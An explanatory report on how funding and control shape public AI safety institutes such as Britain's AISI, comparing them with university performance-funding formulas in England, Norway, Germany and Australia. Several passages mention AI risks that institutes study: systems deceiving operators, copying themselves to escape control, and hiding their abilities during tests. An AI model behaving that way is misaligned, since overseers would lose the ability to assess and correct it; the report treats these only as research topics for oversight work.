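# How Funding Rules and Institutional Autonomy Shape the Agendas of Public AI Safety Institutes

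## What public AI safety institutes do and who decides their work

An AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI systems, studies their risks and advises government about them. The United Kingdom founded the first in November 2023, and nine countries and the European Union now cooperate through an international network of institutes. The institutes mainly study frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Private companies build nearly all of these models. Governments fund the institutes and write their remits, the official statements of what each should work on. Funding and control can affect which risks an institute studies and how freely it reports on them, as they do in universities and older public laboratories.

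### Testing, research, grants, advice and standards

Most of the work starts with evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI system can do or tends to do. Institutes often run them before a company releases the system. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the international network's first guidance for evaluators, which covers the main stages. The evaluator decides what question the test should answer, picks suitable benchmarks (standard sets of tasks), and uses the same settings across models so that the scores can be compared. The next stage is elicitation, which means trying to get the best performance the model is capable of, because too little effort will understate a dangerous ability. The evaluator also keeps logs and checks them for bugs.

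In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the British ministry in charge of the institute, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), named four areas for the first tests. The institute would examine how a system could help criminals, hackers or weapon-makers, and how it could harm society, for example through manipulation or biased outputs. It would also look for weaknesses in the safeguards that companies put on their systems, and for abilities that might let a system escape human control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself. The government also said that the institute was not a regulator, would not declare any system safe and would not be responsible for decisions to release one.

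That body is now the AI Security Institute, or AISI. By the spring of 2026 it had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to the ministry's annual report (DSIT, 2026). It needs the companies' consent to do so because it has no legal power to make them share a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. When an MP asked whether the government would give AISI statutory powers, the minister, Feryal Clark, replied that existing regulators were best placed to deal with most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

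Alongside testing, AISI researches how to reduce the risks it finds. The AI Security Institute's *About* page lists work on whether safeguards stop misuse, whether systems behave as their makers intend, and how people could keep control of a system that does not. The institute also has more than £15 million to give to outside research teams and briefs policymakers in Britain and allied governments.

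The American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), leans more towards standards. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the label NIST now uses for AI in general. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* assigns the centre the jobs of writing guidelines, signing voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified tests. In November 2026, NIST used *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) to ask for public comment on draft guidance about uplift, the difference an AI system makes to what a person can do.

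The US government gave CAISI a substantively different remit from the one the British government gave its own institute in 2023. CAISI's national-security tests are to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CAISI is also to compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, and to guard American technology against foreign regulation that the US government considers burdensome. Its list of risks does not include loss of human control, which is one of the four British test areas.

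### How the institutes began

In April 2023 the British government announced a Frontier AI Taskforce and gave it an initial £100 million. That November it held the first international AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, and turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute. According to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), the British institute was the model for later ones in the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore.

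On 21 May 2024, governments at the AI Seoul Summit released a statement of intent to cooperate. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes dates from that November, and its meetings build on the statement, according to Australia's Department of Industry. The network's members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In its mission statement, they agreed to share research and testing "in line with our mandates", so each government kept control of what its own institute would do. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name, which became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the change, and Britain became the coordinator.

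### Priorities, risk-taking and independence

An institute sets its research priorities when it divides staff, computing time and money among possible questions. France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) has published advice on how to do this when resources are short. It recommends that evaluators first ask what decision the work will inform, for whom, and what result would change the next step. It also recommends starting with tests that use few resources and running deeper ones only if the first tests find something. This approach is sensible for testing but harder to apply to a risk that no official has yet thought about, because no decision depends on the results.

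Scientific risk-taking here means being willing to spend money on work that may produce nothing. Exploratory research investigates risks that may not exist or methods that may not be useful, whereas routine testing applies a known method to each new model. In 2023, the British government promised both testing and exploratory projects that industry might neglect.

Independence is an institute's freedom to reach and report findings that its funders, or the companies whose models it tests, would not welcome. Formal independence is set out in law, while actual independence is what staff can do from day to day, and the two often differ. AISI has little formal independence. DSIT's annual report lists two "functionally independent" parts of the ministry, the Government Office for Science and the Regulatory Horizons Council, but not AISI. Outsiders often find actual independence hard to judge because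 some secrecy is legitimate. The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute argues for as much openness as possible about evaluations but would still withhold, for example, datasets on chemical, biological or nuclear hazards. An unpublished result is therefore weak evidence of political interference.

### Four kinds of autonomy

Autonomy is an institute's power to make its own decisions. It can be divided into control over topics, money, staff and publication, and an institute may have some of these but not others.

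In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the minister for science and technology, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute (AISI) would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name reflected a focus on risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. AISI still publishes research under its own name. Its home page features a study in the journal *Science* of how conversational AI persuades people, a topic that is not among the examples in Kyle's letter. This suggests that an institute can publish research and have some discretion within its remit without having the final say on the remit itself.

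Control over staff is also divided. AISI has recruited more than 100 technical specialists, many of them from industry and universities. Senior posts are closer to ministers. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced the new vice-chair, with a statement from the prime minister.

### Five ways to pay for public research

Governments and companies pay for public research in five main ways, and many bodies live on a mixture.

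- A core grant supports an institution's general purposes, with no project or measured result attached. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British funder of ambitious research, receives one in the form that British officials call grant-in-aid.
- A competitive grant goes to the researchers whose proposal a funder prefers to the others. AISI is on the paying side of this arrangement when it supports outside teams.
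- A performance formula hands out money by a rule that rewards measured past results, such as publications, peer-review scores or contract income. In Britain, expert panels grade university research in the Research Excellence Framework, and funding bodies use the grades to divide a large annual sum.
- An appropriation is money that a legislature votes for a stated purpose, usually for one year. A ministerial allocation is a minister's decision about how much of the government's money a body will get. In October 2026, in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the Chancellor announced an extra £120 million for AISI.
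- Fees and company contributions come from the users of a service or from firms with an interest in the work. The same Treasury announcement included a new AI Biosecurity Lab, separate from AISI, to which OpenAI and Anthropic will give up to £200 million in credits for the use of their models.

Model credits can be easy to overlook because they are not cash, but a laboratory that plans its experiments around free use of two companies' models still depends on those companies.

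A public body's funding is usually tied to its legal form. AISI was a directorate of DSIT, a division of the ministry itself. It is not among the agencies, public corporations and other attached bodies listed in DSIT's (2026) statement of who answers for its spending. In July 2026 Andy Burnham's new government broke up DSIT and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). ARIA, by contrast, has its own Act of Parliament, which its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) cites as the basis for its reporting to Parliament. The table compares the two AI institutes with ARIA and the Met Office, Britain's weather service, as examples of other possible forms.

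| Body | Parent organisation | Legal form | Main source of money | Official source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | Cabinet Office; DSIT until the July 2026 reorganisation | Directorate of a ministry | Money voted by Parliament, shared out by the Treasury and ministers | Cabinet Office; AI Security Institute; DSIT |
| CAISSI (US) | NIST | Centre within a federal agency | Congress's annual appropriation to NIST | NIST for parent and form |
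| ARIA (UK) | DSIT, as of July 2026 | Public body with its own Act (2022) | Core grant | DSIT; ARIA |
| Met Office (UK) | DSIT, as of July 2026 | Executive agency, operationally independent | Receipts for most or all of its funding | DSIT |

NIST's page on CAISSI gives no separate budget or founding statute. The network's published lists include the French, Canadian and Singaporean institutes but not their legal form or funding.

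### Why performance formulas matter to bodies that have none

No AI safety institute is known to be funded through a research-performance formula. DSIT, the ministry responsible for AISI, did not have a headline statistic for the institute's work. It reported on AISI under the goal of "technology you can trust", whose only key indicator was the share of adults who had encountered potentially harmful content online.

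University funding formulas are still worth studying, because any target that decides next year's budget leads staff who know about it to shift their effort towards whatever raises the measured result. The 2023 plan for the British institute left room for such a target. The government promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year until 2030, "subject to it demonstrating the continued requirement" for the money, but did not specify what would count as a demonstration. The number of models tested would be an obvious candidate, since officials already quote it. If the Treasury adopted it, a team that spent six months finding out whether models hide their abilities during tests would add almost nothing to the figure, far less than a team that ran a standard test on every new release.

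The comparison with university funding formulas is limited. Such a formula typically divides a sum among many competing institutions by published weights, so a dean can estimate how much money a better score would bring. AISI does not compete with other institutes for its budget, and ministers can weigh its results however they like. Its staff therefore face a vaguer incentive, though possibly a stronger one, because a single decision could change the whole budget.

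### How far to trust the evidence

Researchers have studied the effects of funding on science with methods of very different strength.

Randomised trials give the strongest evidence about cause. For example, a funder might assign applicants by lottery to two kinds of grant. If the groups are large, later differences in their work almost certainly come from the grants. The next best evidence comes from natural experiments, in which a rule or event sorts people into groups. For example, when a funder supports everyone above a cut-off score, researchers can compare the people just above it with those just below. Such comparisons are reliable only if the groups were alike to begin with.

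Before-and-after comparisons follow the same people or institutions through a reform. They are common because governments tend to change the rules for everyone at once, but their results also reflect anything else that changed at the same time. Surveys can uncover motives that publication records don't show, though scientists may blame a funding rule for choices they would have made anyway. A single case can prove that something is possible and show how it happened, but not how often it happens.

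Even a careful trial of grants to biologists may be a poor guide to a government testing body. The evidence on AI safety institutes is directly relevant, but it consists largely of single cases in which several things changed together. In the second half of 2026 alone, AISI moved to a new parent department, was promised £120 million, and lost its assured early access to new American models for 17 days. If its research looks different in 2027, any of these three changes could be a cause, and there may be others.

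## How performance-based funding formulas work

The designers of a performance formula choose what to count, give each item a weight and divide a budget in proportion to the weighted totals. These choices make some kinds of work pay better than others. England's formula for universities multiplies staff numbers by expert grades. Norway's formula counts publications, and since 2025 it has applied only to research institutes and the health sector. The Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, a German network of applied research institutes, rewards contract income. All three formulas were still in use in 2026.

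### England: staff, grades and costs

The Research Excellence Framework (REF) takes place every seven or eight years. Its top grade, 4-star, means "world-leading", and 3-star means "internationally excellent". Research England (2026), the funding body for English universities, has budgeted £2,024 million for quality-related research funding (QR) in 2026–27. The largest part, £1,327 million of "mainstream" QR, depends on the REF. The rest supports activities such as doctoral supervision and research with charities and businesses.

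The mainstream calculation has four main steps, according to UKRI's *Mainstream quality-related research (QR) funding technical guide*. (UKRI, or UK Research and Innovation, is Research England's parent body.)

1. Research England splits the budget into fixed pots. Published work gets 60%, impact outside universities 25% and the research environment 15%. Each broad group of subjects keeps the share it had after the 2014 REF.
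2. For each unit, usually a department, it multiplies the proportion of 4-star work by four and the proportion of 3-star work by one, and adds the two. Anything below 3-star earns nothing.
3. It multiplies that quality score by the number of research staff and by a cost weight, which is 1.6 for laboratory and clinical subjects, 1.3 for an intermediate group and 1.0 for the rest. Universities in London get a further 8% or 12%.
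4. It divides each pot among the units in proportion to their scores.

For example, a chemistry department outside London might have 20 research staff, with panels rating 40% of its work 4-star and 40% 3-star. Its quality score is 4 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.4 = 2.0, so its total is 20 × 2.0 × 1.6 = 64. If a tenth of its work moves up from 3-star to 4-star, the quality score becomes 2.3 and the total 73.6, a rise of 15%. Moving a tenth from 2-star to 3-star would add only 5%. Hiring three more researchers of the same standard would also raise the total to 73.6.

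A higher score brings in more money only if other departments' scores do not rise as much. Suppose ten identical departments, each scoring 64, share a pot of £10 million, and any of them can raise its score to 73.6.

| Departments that improve | Each improving department gets | Each unchanged department gets |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | £1,000,000 |
| One | £1,133,000 | £985,000 |
| Nine | £1,013,000 | £881,000 |
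| All ten | £1,000,000 | – |

If one department improves, it gains £133,000 and the other nine lose that sum between them. Each department earns more by improving, whatever the others do, but if all ten improve, nobody's income changes. A government may be happy with that, since it gets better research for the same money. It benefits much less if departments raised their scores by choosing and presenting their work more cleverly.

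Because the pots are fixed, chemists compete for this money with other scientists, not historians. Payments also lag years behind the work. The 2026–27 grants still depend on grades from 2021, and the next REF is due in 2029.

Research England is reviewing the formula, and one option is to stop paying for 3-star work. The Russell Group, an association of large research universities, would gain about £50 million a year from this change, according to modelling described in Times Higher Education's *‘Beware trade-offs’ of removing REF funding for 3\* outputs* (2025). The change would also strengthen the incentive to produce 4-star work. If the chemistry department moved a tenth of its work into the 4-star grade, its score would rise by 25% instead of the current 15%.

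The formula determines how much a university receives but places few restrictions on how the university spends it. Research England does not allocate most of its funding to specific activities, so a university may spend it on salaries, buildings, libraries or computing. QR therefore works like a core grant, and any influence it has on what a university does comes from the university's wish to earn more next time.

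### Norway: where the work appears and who wrote it

Norway's formula gives a publication points according to where it appeared, without a panel of experts reading each article. Committees of researchers sort journals, book series and publishers into two levels. Level 2 is for the most prestigious outlets, which may account for no more than about a fifth of the publications in a field. *The Norwegian Model in Norway* (Sivertsen, 2018) lists the points. Sivertsen advised on the formula's design, so is not a neutral observer of it.

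| Type of publication | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Article in a journal or series | 1 | 3 |
| Chapter in an edited book | 0.7 | 1 |
| Whole book | 5 | 8 |

When several institutions contribute to a publication, each multiplies the publication's points by the square root of its share of the authors. Cristin's *Calculation of points for academic publications* adds a multiplier of 1.3 if any author works at a foreign institution. Suppose that four people write a level 2 journal article, worth 3 points, and that one works at a Norwegian institute and three at universities, one of them abroad. The institute's share is a quarter, the square root of which is a half, so it earns 0.5 × 3 × 1.3 = 1.95 points. The same article in a level 1 journal would earn it 0.65.

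The square root corrected a flaw in the first version, which used the plain fraction. Scientists and doctors often write in large teams, so their institutions collected small fractions. The official *Evaluation of the Norwegian Publication Indicator* (Aagaard, Bloch and colleagues, 2014) found that a humanities professor earned about two and a half times as many points on average as a professor of medicine. Norway had one pot for all subjects, so the imbalance probably moved money between fields unintentionally. The evaluation noted that Denmark, which had copied the Norwegian model, avoided this by giving each main field its own pot.

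Norway removed publication points from university funding in 2025 but kept them for the health sector and research institutes, according to Kanalregisteret's *Academic publishing is no longer part of the funding of higher education* (2024). Research institutes resemble AI safety institutes more than universities do, because research is their main job and many of their customers are government bodies. The institutes' funding scheme covers 33 institutes and research groups. Each receives a fixed sum and a performance-based sum, which depends on contract income, international income, publications, participation in doctoral training, and patents and licences. The Research Council of Norway's *Public basic funding to research institutes and research groups* describes the aim as a balance between quality and relevance. The formula uses publications as a sign of quality and contracts as a sign that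 someone wants the work.

Income can be a misleading measure, however. The Research Council of Norway's annual report on the institutes, *Årsrapport 2025 for forskningsinstitutter omfattet av retningslinjer for statlig grunnbevilgning* (2026), notes that EU grants do not cover the full cost of a project. In 2025 the institutes got 9% of their net income from EU bodies. An institute that wins more of these grants may score better but have to find more money elsewhere to finish the projects.

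The publication rules would also suit an AI safety institute poorly. Under Sikt's *Reporting instructions (NVI)*, a publication counts only if it has independent peer review and appears in an outlet that does not mainly publish one institution's authors. Working reports normally do not count. If AISI published a careful evaluation of a new model on its own website, Norway's formula would give the evaluation no points, even if ministers found it useful.

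### Germany: a core grant that follows contracts

In its early decades, the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft had too little money to do its own research, so it had too little expertise to sell to companies, and the lack of contracts kept it short of money. Military research filled part of the funding gap. The later funding model addressed this problem by tying public money to the contracts the organization won.

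Fraunhofer now has 74 institutes and research units and a budget of €3.6 billion, including €3.2 billion for contract research. About 70% of the contract research revenue comes from industry contracts and publicly financed projects. Federal and state governments provide the remaining 30% or so as a core grant, which Fraunhofer uses for "pre-competitive" research, meaning work too early for a company to sell the results.

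According to Envisioning, a secondary source, the rule dates from 1973, is still in use, and gives each institute a core grant that grows with the income it wins from industry. For example, if every euro from a company brought 30 cents of core grant (an invented rate), a €1 million industry contract would be worth €1.3 million to the institute. Its director would do better financially to choose that contract over a €1.2 million project that earns no bonus.

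This approach avoids some weaknesses of the other two formulas. It needs no panels or journal lists, and a paying customer is harder to fake than a publication. The drawback is that companies' wishes count twice, once through the contract and again through the core grant. An institute that wants a larger core grant for research no company will buy must first sell more contract research, which takes up the time of the same staff. The grant can also fall when an institute most needs it. Norway's technical institutes have seen a marked drop in business income over the past three years, and a core grant tied to contract income would fall most at the institutes where companies had cut back most.

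There is little evidence on how far the rule changed the mix of research. The OECD credits Fraunhofer's combination of core grants, public projects and industry revenue with financial stability and alignment with business needs. That fits the rule's purpose, but Germany set up Fraunhofer to serve industry, and there is no comparable group of institutes without the rule. Industry income was €966 million in 2025, about 30% of the contract research volume, so most of the money came from governments and other public sources even under a rule that favours companies. This suggests that the core grant and public projects left institutes some room for other work, but we can't tell from this what they would have studied under a plain core grant.

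### Why a small amount of money can have a large effect

Norway's publication indicator allocated only about 2% of the funding for universities and colleges. Sivertsen put the value of one point at less than €3,000, which would pay for only a small part of a researcher's year. This seems to give department heads little financial reason to respond to the indicator.

Aagaard and colleagues surveyed researchers and managers and did case studies of four institutions. They found that performance-based money usually shrank as it passed down to individual researchers, but other pressures took its place. Managers set publication targets for each researcher, monitored who met them, published comparisons of points and used points to allocate research resources. Only 34% of researchers responded to the survey, so its percentages should be read with some caution, but the managers' survey and the case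 studies showed the same practices.

These uses went against the intentions of the indicator's designers, who had warned in 2004 that it could not measure an individual's work. *How incentives trickle down* (Aagaard, 2015) examines why many departments followed the national rule closely even though outside pressure to copy it was weak. Practice varied widely between institutions and fields. Humanities and social science departments generally gave the points more weight than others.

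Managers copy a formula because it gives them a number that everyone can look up, and because an official score is easier to defend than a personal judgement when two candidates want the same post. Researchers can also influence their own points directly, which Sivertsen thinks is one reason they paid more attention to publications than to larger parts of the funding system. In Sweden, 24 of the 26 institutions covered by *The multi-layered and multilevel use of bibliometric measures in Swedish universities* used publication or citation measures internally.

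REF grades also affect prestige, because newspapers turn them into rankings and a university can use a high place to attract staff and students. A fall in the rankings may therefore worry a vice-chancellor more than the lost grant. In 2016 Norway's national publication committee, Det nasjonale publiseringsutvalget, advised institutions against using publication points mechanically and said the points should not normally decide careers, hiring or the division of resources. The square-root rule also made it harder to calculate an individual's points.

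Institutions can keep competing for a fixed pot of money even as each point they earn loses value. In Norway, the value of a point fell considerably as institutions earned more of them, but publication growth did not slow.

### Paying for the tasks that can be measured

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) why rewarding a good measure can still be a mistake. They assume that most jobs consist of several tasks and that an employer can measure only some of them. Paying for the measured tasks makes people work harder on those and, if time is short, neglect the others. The employer may then do better with weak rewards or a fixed salary.

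A small version of their model has two tasks. At an AI safety institute, the first might be running standard tests on new models, and the second might be finding out whether models hide their abilities. The assumptions are as follows:

- On a fixed salary, staff already do some of both, because they think the work is worthwhile. The model measures extra effort from that starting point.
- The funder has a measure of the first task, with some random error, and no measure of the second.
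- Pay is a fixed sum plus a bonus, b, for each unit of the measured result.
- Staff dislike risk, so they need compensation for pay that depends partly on luck.
- Extra effort e₁ and e₂ costs staff ½e₁² + ½e₂² + k·e₁·e₂. The number k lies between 0 and 1 and shows how much the tasks compete for the same time and energy.

Staff respond to the bonus by doing more of the first task. For each extra unit, they do k units less of the second. If a unit of the first task is worth v₁ to the funder and a unit of the second is worth v₂, each extra unit of measured work therefore brings a net benefit of v₁ − k·v₂. The best bonus is

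b = (v₁ − k·v₂) / (1 + R·(1 − k²)),

where R combines the amount of error in the measure with the staff's dislike of risk. A less reliable measure makes R larger and the best bonus smaller.

Suppose that v₁ = 1, k = 0.5 and R = 1. If the second task is worthless, the best bonus is 0.57. The best bonus falls to 0.29 if the second task is worth as much as the first, and to zero if it is worth twice as much. If it is worth more than that, the funder would want to penalise the measured work. Measuring the first task perfectly would make R zero, but it would not remove the problem, because the term k·v₂ would still lower the best bonus.

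The result depends heavily on two of the assumptions. The first is that staff would do some work on a fixed salary. If they would do none, a weak bonus leaves the funder with very little of either task. That is a serious objection to core grants for a lazy or badly managed institute, but less so for one whose specialists could earn more elsewhere and took the job for the work itself. The second is that the tasks compete for effort. They might instead help each other, since software built for standard tests could make it easier to investigate hidden abilities. In that case k would be negative, and a larger bonus would increase both kinds of work.

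Holmström and Milgrom also considered putting easily measured tasks in one job with strong rewards and harder-to-measure tasks in another with a fixed salary. A public institute could similarly judge a routine testing team by its output and give a separate research team a core grant. This division is less attractive when the two teams need to learn from each other, for example when researchers discover that a standard test is easy to game.

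The model also assumes that the funder alone sets the strength of the incentive. Norway's ministry chose a weak one, but managers then added their own targets and monitoring. Aagaard and colleagues thought this was hard to prevent because the indicator was simple and open, qualities that people had rightly praised. A funder that publishes a clear score for an institute can attach little money to it, but cannot easily stop managers from using the score to judge their staff.

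## What performance formulas have done to research priorities

Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts that rewarding one measurable task will draw effort away from others. Researchers have been able to test this on universities since the 1990s. A funding formula could lead academics to publish more, publish in different journals, study different subjects, or raise their scores without doing better research. There is fairly good evidence that output rises. There is very little evidence on whether subjects change, which is the effect that would matter most at an AI safety institute. Such a change is hard to measure because databases record papers and citations, not the studies that academics decided not to do.

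### Australia: more papers, and an argument about their quality

In 1995 the Australian government began to allocate some of its university research money by counting publications. An article in *Nature* earned a university the same as an article in a journal that few people read. Butler (2004), in *What happens when funding is linked to publication counts?*, calculated that an article was worth A$761 to a university in 1996 and A$1,089 in 2000. The figure reached A$3,307 in 2002, after the government had made much more money depend on formulas.

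An earlier paper by Linda Butler of the Australian National University, *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* (2003), had already caused concern. It showed that Australia's share of papers in the Science Citation Index, a large database of journal articles, had risen by 25% in a decade. Over the same period, Australia had fallen behind other countries in citation impact, a measure of how often later papers cite a country's work. Butler blamed a culture of evaluation in which universities earned money for the number of papers they published, with little attention to quality.

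For the 2004 paper, Butler sorted journals into quarters by how often other papers cited their articles. The table gives the change in Australian universities' share of the world's papers in each quarter, before and after the government started collecting publication data.

| Journals, ranked by citations per paper | 1981–85 to 1988–92 | 1989–93 to 1996–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Top quarter | −2% | +28% |
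| Second quarter | −8% | +15% |
| Third quarter | +22% | +55% |
| Bottom quarter | −4% | +100% |

Butler tested several other explanations for the jump. New universities accounted for less than a third of the extra papers, and staff numbers grew no faster than before. Hospitals, government research agencies and CSIRO, the national research organisation, were not subject to the formula, and their output had no turning point at that time. University output rose in almost every field. These checks make the case stronger than a simple before-and-after comparison would, but the study covers only one country.

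The timing is a problem for her claim about quality. Australia fell from sixth to tenth place among 11 countries for citation impact between 1988 and 1993. Universities began reporting their publications only in 1993, and the government did not pay for them until 1995. The formula could have caused that fall only if academics had reacted to it years in advance.

In 2017 Peter van den Besselaar, Ulf Heyman and Ulf Sandström re-examined the Australian case with a longer run of data. They concluded that both the quantity and the quality of Australian research had risen and that Butler's main conclusions were wrong. The *Journal of Informetrics* published their paper with comments from Butler and other specialists. Martin (2017) compared the two conclusions in one of these comments, *When social scientists disagree*, and asked how careful researchers could have reached such different results.

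Butler replied that universities knew about the policy and were responding to it well before it formally began. *The effect of the Indonesian higher education evaluation system on conference proceedings* (2019) reports that she also denied that a paper in a low-impact journal must be a poor paper. She pointed out that Australians had published more in high-impact journals too, though that increase was slower. Early reaction is plausible, but it makes her theory harder to test, because almost any change in the early 1990s could then count as a response to the formula. Another commentator, Diana Hicks, wrote about the difficulty of deciding which year a policy began to have effects.

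Some of the disagreement may come from the use of averages. If a country publishes 100 papers with 10 citations each, then adds 20 papers with 4 citations each, its total citations rise from 1,000 to 1,080. Its average falls from 10 to 9, even though nobody's research has become worse. Some Australians read Butler's figures this way and considered them good news. Butler answered that the government had meant to reward quality but was rewarding quantity.

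Both sides agree that Australian output rose. Butler's evidence that it rose fastest in less-cited journals is also fairly strong, because the comparison with hospitals and CSIRO supports it. Her claim that the formula lowered the quality of Australian research is much weaker. The claim that the formula raised quality has a similar weakness. The government overhauled research funding in 2001, and a longer run of data mixes the effects of the publication count with those of later reforms.

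A convincing causal account must also explain how a national rule reaches individual scientists, as *Science of science* (2022) points out. Research on Australia shows part of this link. *Modifying publication practices in response to funding formulas* (Butler, 2003) reports that many universities passed the money on to the departments, or even the individuals, who had "earned" it. Woelert and McKenzie later found that Australian universities overwhelmingly copied the national indicators in their internal rules.

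### Norway: extra points for better journals

The designers of Norway's indicator knew about the Australian case, so they gave extra points to articles in leading journals. *What happens when national research funding is linked to differentiated publication counts?* (Schneider, Aagaard and Bloch, 2016) compared the two countries and found that Norwegian output rose, citation impact stayed about the same, and publications did not shift towards the weakest journals.

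According to the official evaluation of the indicator, total publication points rose by 82% between 2004 and 2012. Norway's research budget also grew sharply in those years, and the number of articles in international databases had started to climb before the indicator existed. Aagaard and colleagues still thought the indicator had probably contributed to the rise, because output grew much faster than resources. They found no sign that researchers were cutting one study into several thin papers.

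Most of the growth came from people who had previously published little or nothing. According to the evaluation, the number of publishing researchers almost tripled. This is hard to reconcile with its other figures. If total points rose by 82% and the average per publishing researcher fell by 9%, the number of such researchers must have roughly doubled. Either increase is far larger than the 21% growth in research staff. Some of the increase could be due to better record-keeping, since institutions now had a reason to register every article.

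*Counterintuitive effects of incentives?* (2017), a reply in the journal that published the comparison, argued that the comparison's conclusions contradicted its evidence. The comparison also calls for caution because Norway's researchers were getting more money during the period, while Australian university funding was extremely tight when Butler's trends appeared. An academic who is short of time and money might well choose the journal most likely to accept a paper, regardless of the points it would earn. The Norwegian evaluation and the comparison with Australia also share three authors, so neither independently confirms the other.

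Extra points for better journals may prevent some harm, but there is little reason to think that they improve research. The evaluators doubted that the indicator was ever meant to improve research, and thought that its two levels existed mainly to discourage easy publications.

If the Treasury rewarded AISI for the number of models it tested, the formula could give thorough evaluations more weight than standard ones. This might protect thorough evaluations, but someone would have to decide which ones qualified. In Norway, many researchers and managers thought the process for classifying journals was opaque and sometimes open to special interests. An AI safety institute would have fewer experts to choose from to classify evaluations, and some of them would work for the companies whose models it tests.

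### Comparing 31 countries

Studies of single countries can't easily separate a formula's effects from those of other changes at the time. In *Do performance-based research funding systems affect research production and impact?*, Checchi, Malgarini and Sarlo (2019) used data on 31 countries from 1996 to 2016. Eighteen of them introduced a performance-based system during that period. The other 13, which either had no such system or had an older one, served as a comparison group. The study used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the countries that reformed.

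The number of publications rose by about 19% when a country introduced a performance formula, and the gain then shrank by about 1.2 percentage points a year. At that rate it would take around 16 years to disappear, much longer than the "few years" in the paper's abstract. The rise was larger in countries that used expert panels than in those that used automatic counts. The formulas had no effect on the share of papers in the top tenth of journals. Citations per paper rose by about five percentage points relative to the world average, but the statistical evidence for this was weak.

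The study could not separate the effect of assessment from that of money, because too few countries had one without the other. Adding controls for research spending and staff meant dropping some countries and filling gaps in the data with estimates. The study also had to give every reform a single starting year. It used 2002 for Australia, although Australian universities had been earning money for publications since 1995, so it counts the early years of the best-known formula as years without one. All three authors worked at ANVUR, the agency that runs Italy's national research assessment, and so had a professional interest in the result.

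A newer paper covering the same 31 countries and period reaches a more cautious conclusion. *How to Pay for Scientific Research* (Checchi, De Fraja and colleagues, 2024) found modest gains in the quantity and prestige of publications. It found no gain across the whole group in influence, a measure of long-term scientific impact, but influence did rise in countries where universities had more freedom over hiring and promotion.

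This may be because a university that controls its own appointments can respond to a formula by recruiting better researchers, whereas one that must follow national pay scales and competitions can do little except ask its existing staff to publish more. However, countries with independent universities differ from others in many ways, so the link may have another cause. If the explanation is right, a performance target would do little good at an AI safety institute that cannot choose or reward its own staff.

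Formulas also explain only a small part of why some countries produce better science than others. Sandström and Van den Besselaar estimate in a ScienceNordic article that total funding accounts for nearly 70% of the differences between countries in highly cited research. The remainder has to cover the share of competitive funding, the use of performance formulas, university autonomy and researchers' freedom to choose their topics. The 70% may be too high because rich countries have advantages besides their research budgets, but changing the formula is unlikely to make up for a shortage of money.

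### Do researchers change subjects?

Researchers would need to compare the same scientists' topics before and after a reform to find out whether formulas change what people study, ideally against a similar group that the reform did not affect. The Australian, Norwegian and international studies did not do this. Butler's figures show that chemists published much more in little-cited journals, but not whether they picked different problems.

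The best-known evidence is indirect. *How Journal Rankings Can Suppress Interdisciplinary Research* (Rafols, Leydesdorff and colleagues, 2012) compared British units for innovation studies, which draws on economics, sociology, engineering and other subjects, with leading British business schools. The innovation units were more interdisciplinary on several measures, but the business schools scored higher on the rank of the journals they published in. Citations to the papers themselves did not support this lead.

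Journal rankings therefore seem to undervalue work that crosses disciplines, at least in this case. The authors expected such rankings to cost interdisciplinary units money and, over time, to push their researchers towards the conventions of a single discipline. The study does not show that this has happened. It covers one pair of fields in one country and measures bias in the rankings, not responses to that bias. Most of the authors worked at the University of Sussex's science policy unit, SPRU, which belongs to the field that the rankings disadvantaged.

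The finding is relevant to the REF, although its panels are supposed to judge the work itself. On a London School of Economics blog, Rafols warned that journal rankings could suppress useful interdisciplinary work if panel members relied on them, "consciously or not". Panels with thousands of papers to read would be tempted to do so. However, the 25% of the REF budget that rewards impact outside universities should favour applied subjects. Universities have less reason to favour local or long-term subjects, because a study of one town's drainage is unlikely to be graded "world-leading" and a ten-year project may miss an assessment altogether. These are predictions from the rules, and there is much less evidence that British researchers have acted this way.

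There is slightly more evidence on local subjects from Norway, where the evaluation found a moderate shift away from publishing in Norwegian in the humanities and social sciences. Language is a rough guide to subject, because people tend to write about Norwegian schools or law in Norwegian. But the number of publications in Norwegian still rose, so local research may have lost some of its share without shrinking. The evaluators also heard complaints that small and interdisciplinary fields had too little say on the committees that ranked journals, but they could not tell how common the problem was.

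*Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation* (Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich, 2019), a paper critical of metrics, lists the main harms that scholars attribute to indicators, including the avoidance of innovative and interdisciplinary topics and the neglect of teaching and public engagement. It also acknowledges that until recently the evidence for these harms was mainly anecdotal.

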